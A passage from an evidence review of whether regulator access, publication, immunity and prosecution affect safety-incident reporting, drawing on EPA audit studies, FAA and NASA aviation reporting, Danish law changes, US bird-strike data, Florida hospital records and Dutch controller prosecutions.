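Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, however, found no clear link between inspections and disclosure. It compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught. The disclosing companies had averaged 0.89 inspections per facility in the previous two years, against 0.37 for the others. But the disclosing companies were also larger and much more likely to be reporting paperwork violations. After controlling for such differences, Stretesky found that each additional inspection raised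 the odds of disclosure by only 4%, which was not statistically significant.

His design may have hidden an effect. The comparison companies were ones the regulator had caught, so they had probably received more attention than the average violator. If inspections both encourage disclosure and catch more violators, both groups will have been inspected often, and the difference between them will shrink. Stafford compared disclosing facilities with all the others. This avoids the problem, but she cannot tell a silent violator from a facility with nothing to disclose. Together, the studies make it likely that regular inspection prompts some disclosure, but how much remains quite uncertain.

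Firms mostly disclose minor violations. Stafford reports that Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of disclosed violations were failures of reporting and recordkeeping, and suspected that firms might be offering them as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away. Stafford found that disclosing a violation did cut a facility's chance of inspection the next year, by about four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. A more favourable reading is also possible, since Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act went on to have better compliance records.

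In these cases, managers decided what to tell a regulator in return for lower penalties. None of the studies measured whether employees wrote more or less in the firm's own records. Workplace injury logs, which inspectors open and act on, provide more direct evidence on that question.

Stafford's results also distinguish between two kinds of legal protection that the survey of manufacturing plants had grouped together. Facilities were more likely to disclose in states that gave them immunity from penalties, but not in states that only kept their audits private.

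## The view that what follows a report matters more than who reads it

A third view of regulator access is that staff report when they think somebody will fix the problem and nobody will punish them unfairly, and that it matters much less who reads the report. People who hold this view would expect Stafford's result that immunity encouraged disclosure and privacy did not.

*Managing a Pragmatic Just Culture Implementation* (Pont, 2019), a master's thesis on air safety, lists three conditions for reporting, none of which concerns who reads the report. Staff must consider the event important, expect the report to make a difference, and feel certain that nobody will punish them for a mistake they disclose.

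In the reporter's inequality, a reader can affect the nurse's decision only by changing the benefit she expects or the sanction she fears. In the earlier example, the inspector's arrival raised her expected cost to $3,000, against a benefit of $1,500. Suppose a law now forbids the inspector to use her report against her. If she trusts the law enough to cut her estimate of the added risk to her licence from 1% to 0.1%, her expected cost falls to $1,200 and she reports again, even though the inspector still reads the report. If she doesn't trust it, her expected cost stays at $3,000 and she doesn't report. Even without the law, prompt repairs would lead her to report if they raised the expected benefit above $3,000.

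### Where just culture draws the line

Just culture is the usual form of that promise in aviation. Its supporters argue that punishing an honest mistake removes one person but leaves in place the confusing procedure or faulty equipment that will lead the next person to make the same mistake, and that it also teaches everyone else to keep quiet.

The promise covers honest mistakes, such as an engineer forgetting to latch an engine cover, but not signing for an inspection that she never carried out. The European Union's regulation on occurrence reporting withholds protection in cases of wilful misconduct, and when someone disregards an obvious risk so seriously that it amounts to a profound failure of professional care. The second exception is roughly what lawyers call gross negligence, so people who were merely careless keep their protection.

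Pont distinguishes this from a "no-blame" policy, under which an employee could break a rule on purpose and then use a report to avoid punishment. He considers negligence and repeated errors the hardest cases to judge, and recommends that companies set up a review group for them. However, courts make the final decision, as they did in a case involving Dutch air traffic controllers.

### Immunity for near midair collisions, 1968 to 1971

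American aviation provides several rough tests of this view, because the government changed reporters' protection and the recipient of their reports at different times.

In January 1968 the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near midair collision that was reported to it, even if the report revealed a violation. *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many people might be keeping quiet for fear of enforcement, and that the reports the FAA did receive were not always informative. The FAA also offered to withhold reports from the public on request. The scheme was meant to last a year, but the FAA extended it to the end of 1971 because it wanted to see whether its safety changes were working (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1969).

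The FAA then withdrew the immunity. According to its official chronology, which the blog Get the Flick reproduced in *FAA History Lesson* (2007), later data had confirmed the findings from 1968 and the agency saw no need to continue.

This is the cleanest test in the series, because the FAA received the reports both before and after it stopped guaranteeing immunity. It still invited reports, and its 1972 circular, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, promised that the agency's response would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature". But the circular also dropped the offer to withhold reports from the public, so fear of publicity may have contributed to what followed.

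Eisenbraun (1980) wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports "fell dramatically" and the FAA abandoned the scheme. He gave no figures and relied on testimony to Congress from aviation groups campaigning to keep a later immunity. He also dated the withdrawal to about a year after the scheme began, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four years. The FAA published a study of the 1968 reports, *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969), but a total for that year alone could not show what happened after 1971.

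The fall was temporary. A federal table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, lists 568 reports in 1980, when the FAA no longer offered immunity for reports made directly to it.

### The move from the FAA to NASA

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody warned the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

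The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme for hazards of every kind. It again offered immunity, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to the agency's earlier research on near midair collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The main pilots' union wanted a third party to process the reports.

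In April 1976 the FAA gave that job to NASA, the space agency, which had no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System worked as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or other witness sent NASA a report with a detachable strip carrying their name.
2. NASA staff checked whether it described a crime or an accident. Only those reports went to other agencies with the name attached.
3. An analyst telephoned the reporter if anything needed explaining.
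4. The analyst returned the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removed other identifying details, ideally within 72 hours.
5. NASA entered the anonymous account in a database and warned the FAA and others about hazards.

If anyone had filed a report on time, the FAA waived punishment for everybody involved in the incident, with much the same exceptions as before.

Eisenbraun says the number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to its summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Over the first three years it received more than 5,000 a year, while the system's designers had expected 2,000. If the tenfold figure is right, the FAA's own programme had been receiving only about 150 a quarter.

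The FAA offered immunity in both 1975 and 1976, but reporting rose sharply only when NASA replaced it as the recipient. This is hard to reconcile with the third view in its simplest form. Supporters can reply that pilots had not believed the FAA's promise but did believe NASA's, so their expectations about punishment still explain the difference. That is plausible, but it means the reader's identity matters, because it affects whether people believe the promise.

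Alongside the move to NASA, the FAA persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the system to their members, and agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Nobody can say how much of the rise in reporting came from these other changes.

Reporters could also see results. NASA issued 130 alerts in the first quarter and received responses to 108. In one later case, a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA had already received one such report, so it told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

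None of this shows that pilots would be candid with a regulator who could read their names, and the FAA itself thought they wouldn't be. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

### The narrower immunity of 1979

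In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would abolish the immunity but keep reports anonymous. The president of the airline pilots' union replied that nobody would then provide detailed information. After pressure from Congress, Bond accepted a compromise:

| | 1976 terms | 1979 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who escaped a penalty | Everyone involved in a reported incident | Only the person who filed |
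| Earlier violations | No bar | Any violation since the programme began ruled out the waiver |
| Official finding of a violation | None, because the FAA stopped investigating | Possible, but without a fine or suspension |
| Use of the report itself | Barred by agreement with NASA | Barred by regulation, except for crimes and accidents |

There was no lasting drop in reporting after the change in immunity, although reporting should have dropped if immunity were all that mattered. Reports had risen from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA had processed its 500,000th report by April 2001 and had received more than 558,000 about a year later, as it noted in *ASRS*. A temporary dip is possible, because Eisenbraun wrote too soon after the change to give a yearly count.

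Rising numbers don't prove that pilots stayed as candid as before, however. Under the 1979 terms, a pilot who thinks someone else has seen his mistake gains by filing, because the report protects him if the FAA finds out another way. One report used to protect the whole crew, but now each member has to file. Eisenbraun predicted that this could keep the number of reports up while changing their character. Some of the growth may therefore come from several crew members reporting the same incident to protect themselves from punishment.

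NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is still running. NASA marked its 50th anniversary in April 2026 with *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and in May and June it asked users about planned changes to the *ASRS Database Online*. The year before, a federal notice had led Cowing (2025) to ask, in *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?*, whether the government meant to close the system. NASA told him that the notice was a routine paperwork renewal, and EAA's *Comments Open on NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2025) gave recreational pilots the same reassurance.

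The FAA still pays for the system and offers the waiver. According to Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, the waiver's present terms resemble those of 1979. The reporter must file within 10 days, and the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal. A person can use the waiver only once every five years.

### Why recorded losses of separation more than doubled in 2012

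Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, such as three miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near airports. When two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, controllers call it a loss of separation.

For years the FAA, which employs most American controllers, gave them and their managers reasons not to record these events. Controllers risked punishment, and managers' pay rises often depended on low error counts, as Mills (2013) explains in *Incident Reporting Systems*. Managers at one Texas facility deliberately misclassified errors.

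In 2008 the FAA began introducing a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme for air traffic controllers, which reached every facility by October 2010. It also removed controllers' names from its compulsory reports. In February 2012 it began counting losses of separation that software detected at the facilities that guide aircraft to and from airports.

Recorded incidents of airplanes flying too close together rose from 1,895 in fiscal year 2011 to 4,394 in 2012. The FAA attributed the rise to increased reporting and automatic detection, according to *Incidents of Airplanes Flying Too Close Together Doubled in 2012* (Bellamy, 2013). The rise is poor evidence that people report more once they stop fearing punishment.

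The 1,895 and 4,394 figures are not comparable, because only the second includes losses of separation from causes other than controllers' errors, such as pilots' mistakes. Guzzetti (2013), then the federal official in charge of aviation audits, told the Senate in *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives* that the comparable figure for 2012 might be as high as 2,509. He warned that the FAA's data did not allow an exact count. On his figure, the rise was at most about 32%, not 132%.

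Software probably accounts for much of the rest. Controllers filed only 7.5% more confidential reports in fiscal year 2012 than the year before, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Organization 2012 Safety Report*. Those reports don't enter the official count directly. Mills explains that the FAA agreed to keep them separate because controllers feared that their managers would use them.

Federal auditors had already questioned the FAA's explanation for an earlier jump, from 1,234 controller errors in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. News coverage such as AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* later applied their doubts to 2012. The audit itself, DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), allows a rough breakdown of the 653 additional errors:

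| Source of the increase, 2009 to 2010 | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres that had used automatic detection for years | 136 | 21% |
| Southern California landings that the FAA reclassified as errors | 147 | 23% |
| Everything else | 370 | 57% |

Errors at the high-altitude centres rose by 39%. Candour can hardly explain that rise, because software would have caught the errors anyway. The auditors concluded that controllers were making more errors. Candour doesn't explain the reclassified landings either, which had been legal under a waiver that the FAA's safety office later revoked. It can therefore explain at most 57% of the total increase, and it may explain far less. If errors rose equally fast elsewhere, the real increase and the reclassified landings together account for about 620 of the 653 additional errors.

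The same audit contains better evidence for the third view. About half of the events that controllers described in confidential reports to a protected programme were missing from the FAA's main database, so local managers didn't know about them. Some of these events were only potential losses of separation, which may not have belonged in the main database, so the figure overstates how much controllers were concealing. Even so, the figure compares two channels open to the same people at the same time, which the yearly totals don't.

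### What stops hospital staff from reporting

Researchers have asked about obstacles more directly in hospitals. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (Fujita, Seto and colleagues, 2021) summarised earlier studies of why staff don't report to their own hospital. The obstacles included fear of blame, too little feedback, weak organisational support and a belief that reporting would not make patients safer. Staff reported more when the form took less time, when they had a list of what to report and when they could stay anonymous, which suggests that workload and unclear definitions matter too.

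Fear of sanctions appeared separately, among the obstacles to reporting by hospitals to national systems.

Fujita and colleagues also surveyed 3,215 Japanese hospitals, and directors or patient safety managers at 603 of them replied. These hospitals averaged about four internal reports per bed each year. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that hospitals using root cause analysis, a structured search for an event's underlying causes, had 1.33 more reports per bed than those that did not. Turning reports into manuals or case studies was associated with 0.70 more.

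We would expect this if staff report more when they see results, but the direction of cause is uncertain. A hospital with many reports has more reason to analyse them, and a well-run hospital may both receive more reports and analyse them. Fewer than one in five hospitals replied, and those that take reporting seriously were probably more likely to reply.

HHS OIG's 2012 review allows a rough estimate of how much underreporting comes from fear of outsiders. Hospitals' reporting systems missed 86% of harm events, and administrators said that staff had not seen most of these as reportable. If they were right, fear can explain at most the remaining 25 percentage points, or about 29% of the missing reports. If fear explained all of that 29%, and a third of the fear was of outsiders rather than managers or colleagues, fear of outsiders would account for about a tenth of the missing reports. The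 true share was probably lower, since administrators had other explanations for the events in that 29%.

That estimate applies to hospitals where almost no outsiders read the logs. It suggests that keeping regulators out does little to make a log complete, but it can't show how staff would react if inspectors started reading the logs.

### Can immunity shelter bad conduct?

Bond objected that the original immunity let pilots escape punishment even for violations committed in full public view. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

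John Burton, the congressman who led the inquiry, replied that the FAA was responsible for much of this. In about 28% of the blocked cases, it had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. If both shares refer to Bond's 116 cases, about 37 cases over two years fall outside these two groups. Managers of the NASA system also examined 175 cases from 1978 in which the FAA had asked about an incident and learned that a report was on file. In 21 of these, the waiver did not apply, for reasons such as deliberate action by the pilot, but FAA staff had apparently not realised that they could proceed.

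Defenders of immunity accepted that some people abused it, but thought the thousands of frank reports outweighed the abuse. The 1979 terms were a better response. They stopped one person's report from protecting a whole crew and denied the waiver to repeat offenders, and the system kept growing.

The controllers' programme shows that exceptions also need someone to enforce them. Committees made up of an FAA manager, a safety official and a union representative decide which reports qualify. Guzzetti found that these committees had accepted reports of misconduct, such as a controller watching a personal video player on duty, and that the FAA had no process for reviewing their decisions. He warned that controllers could come to see the programme as an amnesty.

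The committees also often rejected extra training for controllers after an error, according to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013). This is harder to defend than leniency about punishment, because the argument for protecting reporters is that their reports lead to problems being fixed, and a controller who lacks a skill needs training.

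## What happened to reporting when records became public

The three views differ on whether staff report less because a regulator reads their reports or only because the reports reach people beyond the regulator. The best test is a place where the regulator had been reading the reports for years before outsiders obtained them, and Denmark comes closest.

### Denmark's forced release of 1997

In the 1990s, Danish pilots filed reports on in-flight incidents, though the law didn't require them to. Both the airlines and the national regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration, used the reports. The law didn't stop journalists from requesting a report or prosecutors from charging a pilot who had broken the rules, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the Danish government's paper for an international conference.

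In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal what the reports contained. Christensen (2007), who was the regulator's director of quality and analysis, described what followed in *Learning from Incidents*. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

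The regulator could read the reports in both years, so its access can't explain the fall. Safer flying probably doesn't explain it either, because incidents would have had to halve in two years. The fall is therefore good evidence that publication discourages reporting, at least where the law doesn't protect the people who report. It doesn't show whether pilots filed fewer reports or airlines passed fewer on. Christensen gave only the ratio, without the counts behind it.

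The case still gives some support to people who oppose regulator access. Journalists could obtain these reports under freedom of information law only because a public authority held them, rather than the airlines alone. Giving a regulator access can therefore lead to publication unless the law also keeps the regulator's copy confidential.

### The Danish law of 2001

The regulator began discussing a new system with the transport ministry in 1998. By 2000, the regulator, the air traffic control company and the professional associations all worried that controllers were hiding losses of separation for fear of punishment. They put their case to a parliamentary committee, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

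SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, describes Denmark's reporting rules. Pilots, controllers and mechanics must report listed types of occurrence, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Freedom of information law no longer covers the reports, and leaking one is an offence. Employers may still retrain controllers or take them off duty, but not as punishment.

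Reporting rose soon after the law took effect in August 2001. The figures for controllers come from the head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. The psychologist Patrick Hudson passed them on to the Dutch parliament in *Drawing the Line*, where he urged the Netherlands to copy the Danish system.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' flight reports | Baseline | More than 75% higher in the first two years |
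| Losses of separation reported by controllers | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year, two years later |
| Controllers' reports of all kinds | Losses of separation only | 980 in the first year |
| All reports to the regulator | No comparable figure | 3,617 in 2002 |

The regulator read pilots' flight reports both before and after the law, so its access to them stayed the same while the rules on publication and punishment changed. Pilots filed roughly 2,500 of these reports in 2002, about 69% of that year's total. Many of the controllers' reports described events that nobody had previously reported to the regulator, so its access to air traffic control grew, and controllers reported more. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a regulator's access is enough to silence people, though controllers gained immunity at the same time.

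The rise in reporting is weaker evidence of publication's effect than the earlier fall was, because the law made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment, all at the same time. Any one of these changes could have produced much of the increase. The figures also come from the regulator and the air traffic control company, which had both wanted the law, and nobody compared Denmark with a similar country that kept its old rules.

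Some of the growth may also come from double counting. If a pilot reports an incident that a controller caused, the controller is protected only if he reports it too. Both therefore have a reason to report the same event, much as American pilots did after 1979.

It is also unclear whether the law did more than reverse the earlier fall in reporting. The Danish government reported a 75% rise but didn't give the base year. If flight reports had halved by 1998 and were still at that level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of the 1996 number.

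### American bird strikes after the database opened

A similar case in the United States had a very different result. Since 1990 the FAA has collected reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, mostly from airport staff, pilots and airlines. It had promised them not to make their reports public. After a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese and came down in the Hudson River in January 2009, the Associated Press asked for the whole database.

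The FAA agreed, but in March it also proposed a rule to keep the data secret. In *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), it argued that releasing raw figures would make candid airports and airlines look dangerous and might lead them to stop reporting. Most of the 47 public comments opposed secrecy, according to the FAA's notice withdrawing the plan, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009). The transport secretary had intervened before the withdrawal, and the database went online in April.

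The counts below come from FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States 1990–2024* (2025).

| Year | Reported strikes | Strikes that damaged the aircraft | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,122 | 372 | 18% |
| 2008 (last full year of secrecy) | 7,638 | 527 | 7% |
| 2009 | 9,509 | 609 | 6% |
| 2013 | 11,408 | 616 | 5% |
| 2024 | 22,372 | 823 | 4% |

Reports rose by 24% in 2009, the year the database opened to the public. Mike Begier, who coordinated the government's work on airport wildlife, told FlightGlobal (2009) that officials had thought "people might stop reporting". But publicity about bird strikes after the Hudson landing could easily have hidden a small chilling effect that year. The longer record is more useful, and it shows reports growing by about 7% a year both from 1990 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2024.

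Bird numbers and air traffic were also growing, so the counts alone don't prove that people stayed candid. But in a study for the FAA, Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist who had helped build the database, estimated that people reported 42% of strikes in 2004 to 2008 and 47% in 2009 to 2013 (Avionics Today, *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting*, 2015).

Reports of harmless bird strikes grew much faster than reports of damaging ones. This also suggests that fear did not suppress reporting, since frightened staff should stop reporting harmless strikes first. Part of the later growth came from an FAA requirement, in place since 2012, that its air traffic staff report every bird strike they learn of. They supplied about a tenth of the reports in 2024.

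Publication also exposed some missing reports. Teterboro Airport in New Jersey had reported 46 strikes in the first seven months of 2008 but only 12 in the same months of 2009. When the Associated Press asked why, the airport found that it had left out 16 of its 28 strikes, according to Fox News' *Bird-Plane Strike Incidents May Pass 10,000, a First* (2010). The airport's managers called this an oversight. The omission might have been an attempt to look safer, but across the country more airports reported an increase in strikes from the year before (351) than a decrease (218).

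Both regulators released previously withheld reports, yet reporting halved in Denmark and kept growing in the United States. The most likely reason is that the American reports were about bird strikes, which are rarely anyone's fault. A Danish pilot's report could describe his own mistake, and a prosecutor could use it against him, whereas an American airport risked bad publicity at most. If that is right, publication most discourages reports that could get the reporter into trouble, and the bird-strike figures are a poor guide to how people would treat a log of their own errors.

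### Florida opens hospital records to patients

Hospital reports often describe somebody's mistake. In November 2004 Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a right to see "any records" that a hospital makes or receives about an adverse medical incident. The right covers near misses as well as injuries. The amendment's text, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 938* (2005), keeps other patients' names secret. According to *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (Justia, 2017), people suing for malpractice can also use the amendment to obtain reports about other patients.

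The state's hospital regulator already received reports of serious incidents, so the main change was that patients and their lawyers could now read hospitals' records. This should have been a good test of the hospital executives' prediction that a non-confidential system would discourage staff from reporting.

The best-known account is *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (Barach, 2005). Paul Barach, an anaesthetist and patient safety dean at the University of Miami, wrote that reporting "started to decline" after the vote. He had heard that some hospitals had stopped holding the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications, or had begun using fictitious data in them. He also said that many hospitals were telling doctors and nurses not to discuss an adverse event without a lawyer present.

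Barach's claim is plausible, but he strongly opposed the amendment and gave no figures. His claim also concerns the frankness of reports as much as their number. No count of Florida's incident reports from before and after the vote has been found to test it. Even a clear fall would be difficult to interpret, because voters approved another amendment on the same day that threatened doctors with the loss of their licence after three malpractice findings, and a state law passed that year had set up a voluntary reporting system for near misses.

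The amendment does show that a later vote can undo a promise of confidentiality. The Florida Senate's *Open Government Sunset Review of the Public Records Exemption* (2002) explained that hospitals sent the regulator an annual summary of incidents and a report on each serious one within 15 days, and that litigants could obtain neither. A hospital that reported candidly in 2002 because of this protection could not have known that voters would override it two years later. In the *Charles* case, a hospital gave both kinds of report to the patient's side, according to the National Law Review.

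Danish journalists had needed the regulator's copy of the records, but Florida's Amendment 7 lets patients get records directly from the hospital. Keeping the regulator out would therefore not have helped Florida's hospitals much.

### States that named hospitals

Several American states had already made hospitals' reports public. *How States Report Medical Errors to the Public* (Marchev, Rosenthal and Booth, 2003) is based on interviews with officials in 19 of the 21 states that required hospitals to report serious errors. Seven states released reports on individual incidents, though usually only to people who asked. Colorado put them on a website under the hospital's name.

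Officials in every state said that hospitals reported too little, whether or not the law kept the reports confidential. They blamed unclear definitions, poor internal systems, the work involved and weak enforcement, as well as fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Most said their reporting system had not led to more malpractice suits.

Confidentiality was therefore not enough to produce full reporting. But the interviews can't show whether publicity made underreporting worse, because officials described the problem without measuring it. They would have complained of underreporting whether their state captured 60% of serious events or 10%. Marchev and colleagues also provided no counts from before and after a state began naming hospitals, so their work doesn't show how naming affected reporting.

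In a report released in 2001, New York named only the hospitals with the lowest reporting rates, to press them to report more. Ordinary league tables, by contrast, tend to embarrass hospitals that report a lot. Marchev and colleagues did not record whether New York's approach worked. A hospital could presumably have got off the list by sending in more trivial reports.

Birnbaum (2008), in *Mandatory public reporting*, reviewed early experience with state laws requiring hospitals' adverse event rates to be published. He argued that these rates need common definitions and must allow for differences between hospitals' patients. Otherwise, a hospital that counts carefully or treats sicker people will look more dangerous than others.

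### Do anonymised totals have the same effect?

Publishing the number of reports should discourage reporting much less than publishing the reports themselves. A Danish pilot who reads that the regulator received 3,617 reports last year has no more reason to expect punishment than before.

The available figures fit this. Denmark's regulator published an anonymised annual report in the first years of the new system, and from 2004 it added analysis and described what it had done in response. Incident reports still averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, slightly above the 2002 figure. Pennsylvania published totals without naming hospitals. Healthcare facilities there filed 195,832 reports in 2006, nearly 26,000 more than in 2005 (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2007). About 96.5% of these described events that harmed nobody, which are the easiest for staff to leave unreported.

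A rough before-and-after comparison of the bird-strike database shows no sign that reporting fell after the first public summary appeared in November 1995. Reports had risen by 33% over the previous five years, and they rose by 113% over the next five. The summary probably didn't cause the faster growth, because government specialists also began adding strikes from other sources in 1995.

None of these cases includes a comparison with a similar place that published nothing, so a small chilling effect could have gone unnoticed, although a collapse in reporting like Denmark's in 1998 would have been noticed.

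Totals are harmless only while the organisations behind them stay anonymous, which is difficult in a small industry. Marchev and colleagues warned that states must check whether other details in a summary would identify a hospital. Christensen told his audience that aircraft straying onto runways in Denmark was mainly a problem in leisure flying, at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. He didn't name the airport, but Danish pilots could probably have guessed it.

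## What happened after air traffic controllers were prosecuted

Reporting in Denmark fell after publication, but pilots there also had reason to worry about prosecutors. Prosecutors in the Netherlands and Switzerland went further and charged air traffic controllers over incidents that hurt nobody. The Dutch data include yearly counts of the reports that controllers had most reason to withhold, while the Swiss data are only national totals, which are much harder to interpret.

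### The Schiphol incident

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet began its take-off in fog at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its pilots saw a tow truck pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway in front of them and stopped in time.

SKYbrary's account of the legal process, *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, explains how the tower came to clear the take-off. An assistant controller, who had no ground-radar screen, misjudged the tow's position after unclear radio messages. The trainee controller responsible for the runway saw the tow at the runway's edge on his screen and thought it had finished crossing. His coach was also the tower's supervisor. The buttons for the stop lights at the crossing were on a new panel with ambiguous labels. LVNL, which runs Dutch air traffic control, made 23 recommendations, all about matters such as equipment, staffing and procedures.

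In December 2000 the aviation prosecutor charged all three under a law against providing air traffic control in a way that causes or could cause danger. Hudson told the Dutch parliament that almost anything could fall under this law. Incidents are usually worth reporting because they created some danger, so a controller who reported his own mistake could be giving the prosecutor grounds to charge him.

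In August 2001 a judge fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In November 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) records how both sides remembered what followed. Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, said that controllers refused to report their own serious incidents, saying, "I'm not going to write myself a ticket." LVNL thought prosecutors should have charged LVNL itself instead of the controllers, since it had trained them, installed the buttons and written the procedure.

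Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the case, saw it as the start of just culture in the Netherlands. She believed she had to act because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. Ideally, she said, LVNL, the inspectorate and the aviation police would handle incidents well enough to leave prosecutors with nothing to do.

### When Dutch reports fell

Accounts agree that reporting fell but differ on when. LVNL (2024) wrote that reports "tumbled" after the convictions of 2002, whereas Flight International wrote that the fall began with the prosecution in 2000. The yearly counts are in the *Safety Evolution Guide*, a description of LVNL's practices by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. The counts cover only reported incidents that air traffic control had caused.

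| Year | Reported incidents caused by air traffic control | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Charges in December |
| 2001 | 36 | First trial in August |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal verdict in November |
| 2003 | 27 | Case over |
| 2004 | 45 | Case over |

The appeal verdict can't have started the fall, which began in 2001, and it came too late in 2002 to explain much of that year's drop. The charges or the first trial are more likely causes, but yearly figures can't separate them. Another chart of LVNL's reports, covering 1999 to 2008 and reproduced in a thesis discussed below, also shows a dip in 2001.

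The number of reports fell by 42% from 2000 to 2002, slightly less than the usual claim that it halved. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the numbers are small. A yearly count that averages 45 typically varies by about seven by chance, but this one fell by 19 and stayed down for a second year.

LVNL's safety improvements might have prevented some incidents, but they are unlikely to explain the fall, because the count returned to 45 in 2004. A wider European trend is also unlikely to explain it. A safety official at Eurocontrol told Flight International that no similar reduction had appeared across Europe, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new.

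Fear of prosecution is therefore the best remaining explanation. CANSO adds that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations, so the reports they still filed may also have become less useful.

None of these accounts mentions a change in what the aviation regulator could read, so the fall in reporting is evidence about prosecution, not regulator access. Reporting fell by two-fifths even though the first court imposed small fines and the appeal court imposed no penalty, which suggests that the penalty matters less than the prosecution itself.

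### What pilots and controllers gave as their reasons

For his master's thesis at Lund University, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009), Hans Houtman looked for the reasons behind such silence. He had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL. He interviewed 57 people, including pilots, controllers, police officers, judges and insurers, and collected questionnaires from 35 student pilots.

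One group of interviewees were pilots and controllers who had never faced a judicial investigation. Not all of them had reported every incident. Fear of prosecution often came third or fourth on their lists of reasons for staying silent, after personal reasons such as shame. They also mentioned paperwork, incidents that seemed too minor, and earlier reports that had changed nothing.

Controllers were more consistent about what they did report. They filed a report if the aircraft's systems had recorded the incident or the other party was likely to report it. Some gave the absence of a recording as a reason not to report. Either fear or shame would produce this pattern.

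Underreporting was also common where prosecution seems to have played little part. Two balloon pilots told Houtman that most incidents in their sport went unreported, and that people reported accidents only when the media had mentioned them.

Houtman also interviewed people involved in 18 accidents and incidents that had led to a judicial investigation. Five said that people shared less information and reported fewer incidents afterwards, five saw no change, and eight didn't know. None said they had withheld safety information from investigators at the time, and seven thought they had incriminated themselves when talking to the police. If these accounts are typical, people under investigation often talk freely, but they and their colleagues sometimes report less afterwards.

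Houtman concluded that he had proved that judicial investigations lead to fewer reports. His interviews show only that many people saw the courts as a threat and that some said they had changed their behaviour. The questionnaires add little, because the students who answered them had flown no more than 20 hours. Houtman also worked for LVNL, which had strongly opposed the Schiphol prosecution.

Houtman's comparison with shipping deals more directly with who reads a report. Ships' pilots, who guide vessels in and out of port, had to report incidents on set forms. The police then demanded the forms for their own investigations, a use they weren't designed for. Houtman says, without giving counts, that pilots filed fewer forms and began holding closed meetings to learn from one another. If he is right, the pilots kept discussing their mistakes but wrote fewer of them down. An inspector would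 then have a poorer log, even if the pilots learned as much as before.

### Two airlines that saw no effect

Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines for their figures. Each had had an accident that led to a judicial investigation and, in one case, a prosecution. Both airlines said reporting had not fallen after the accident or at any later stage of the legal process.

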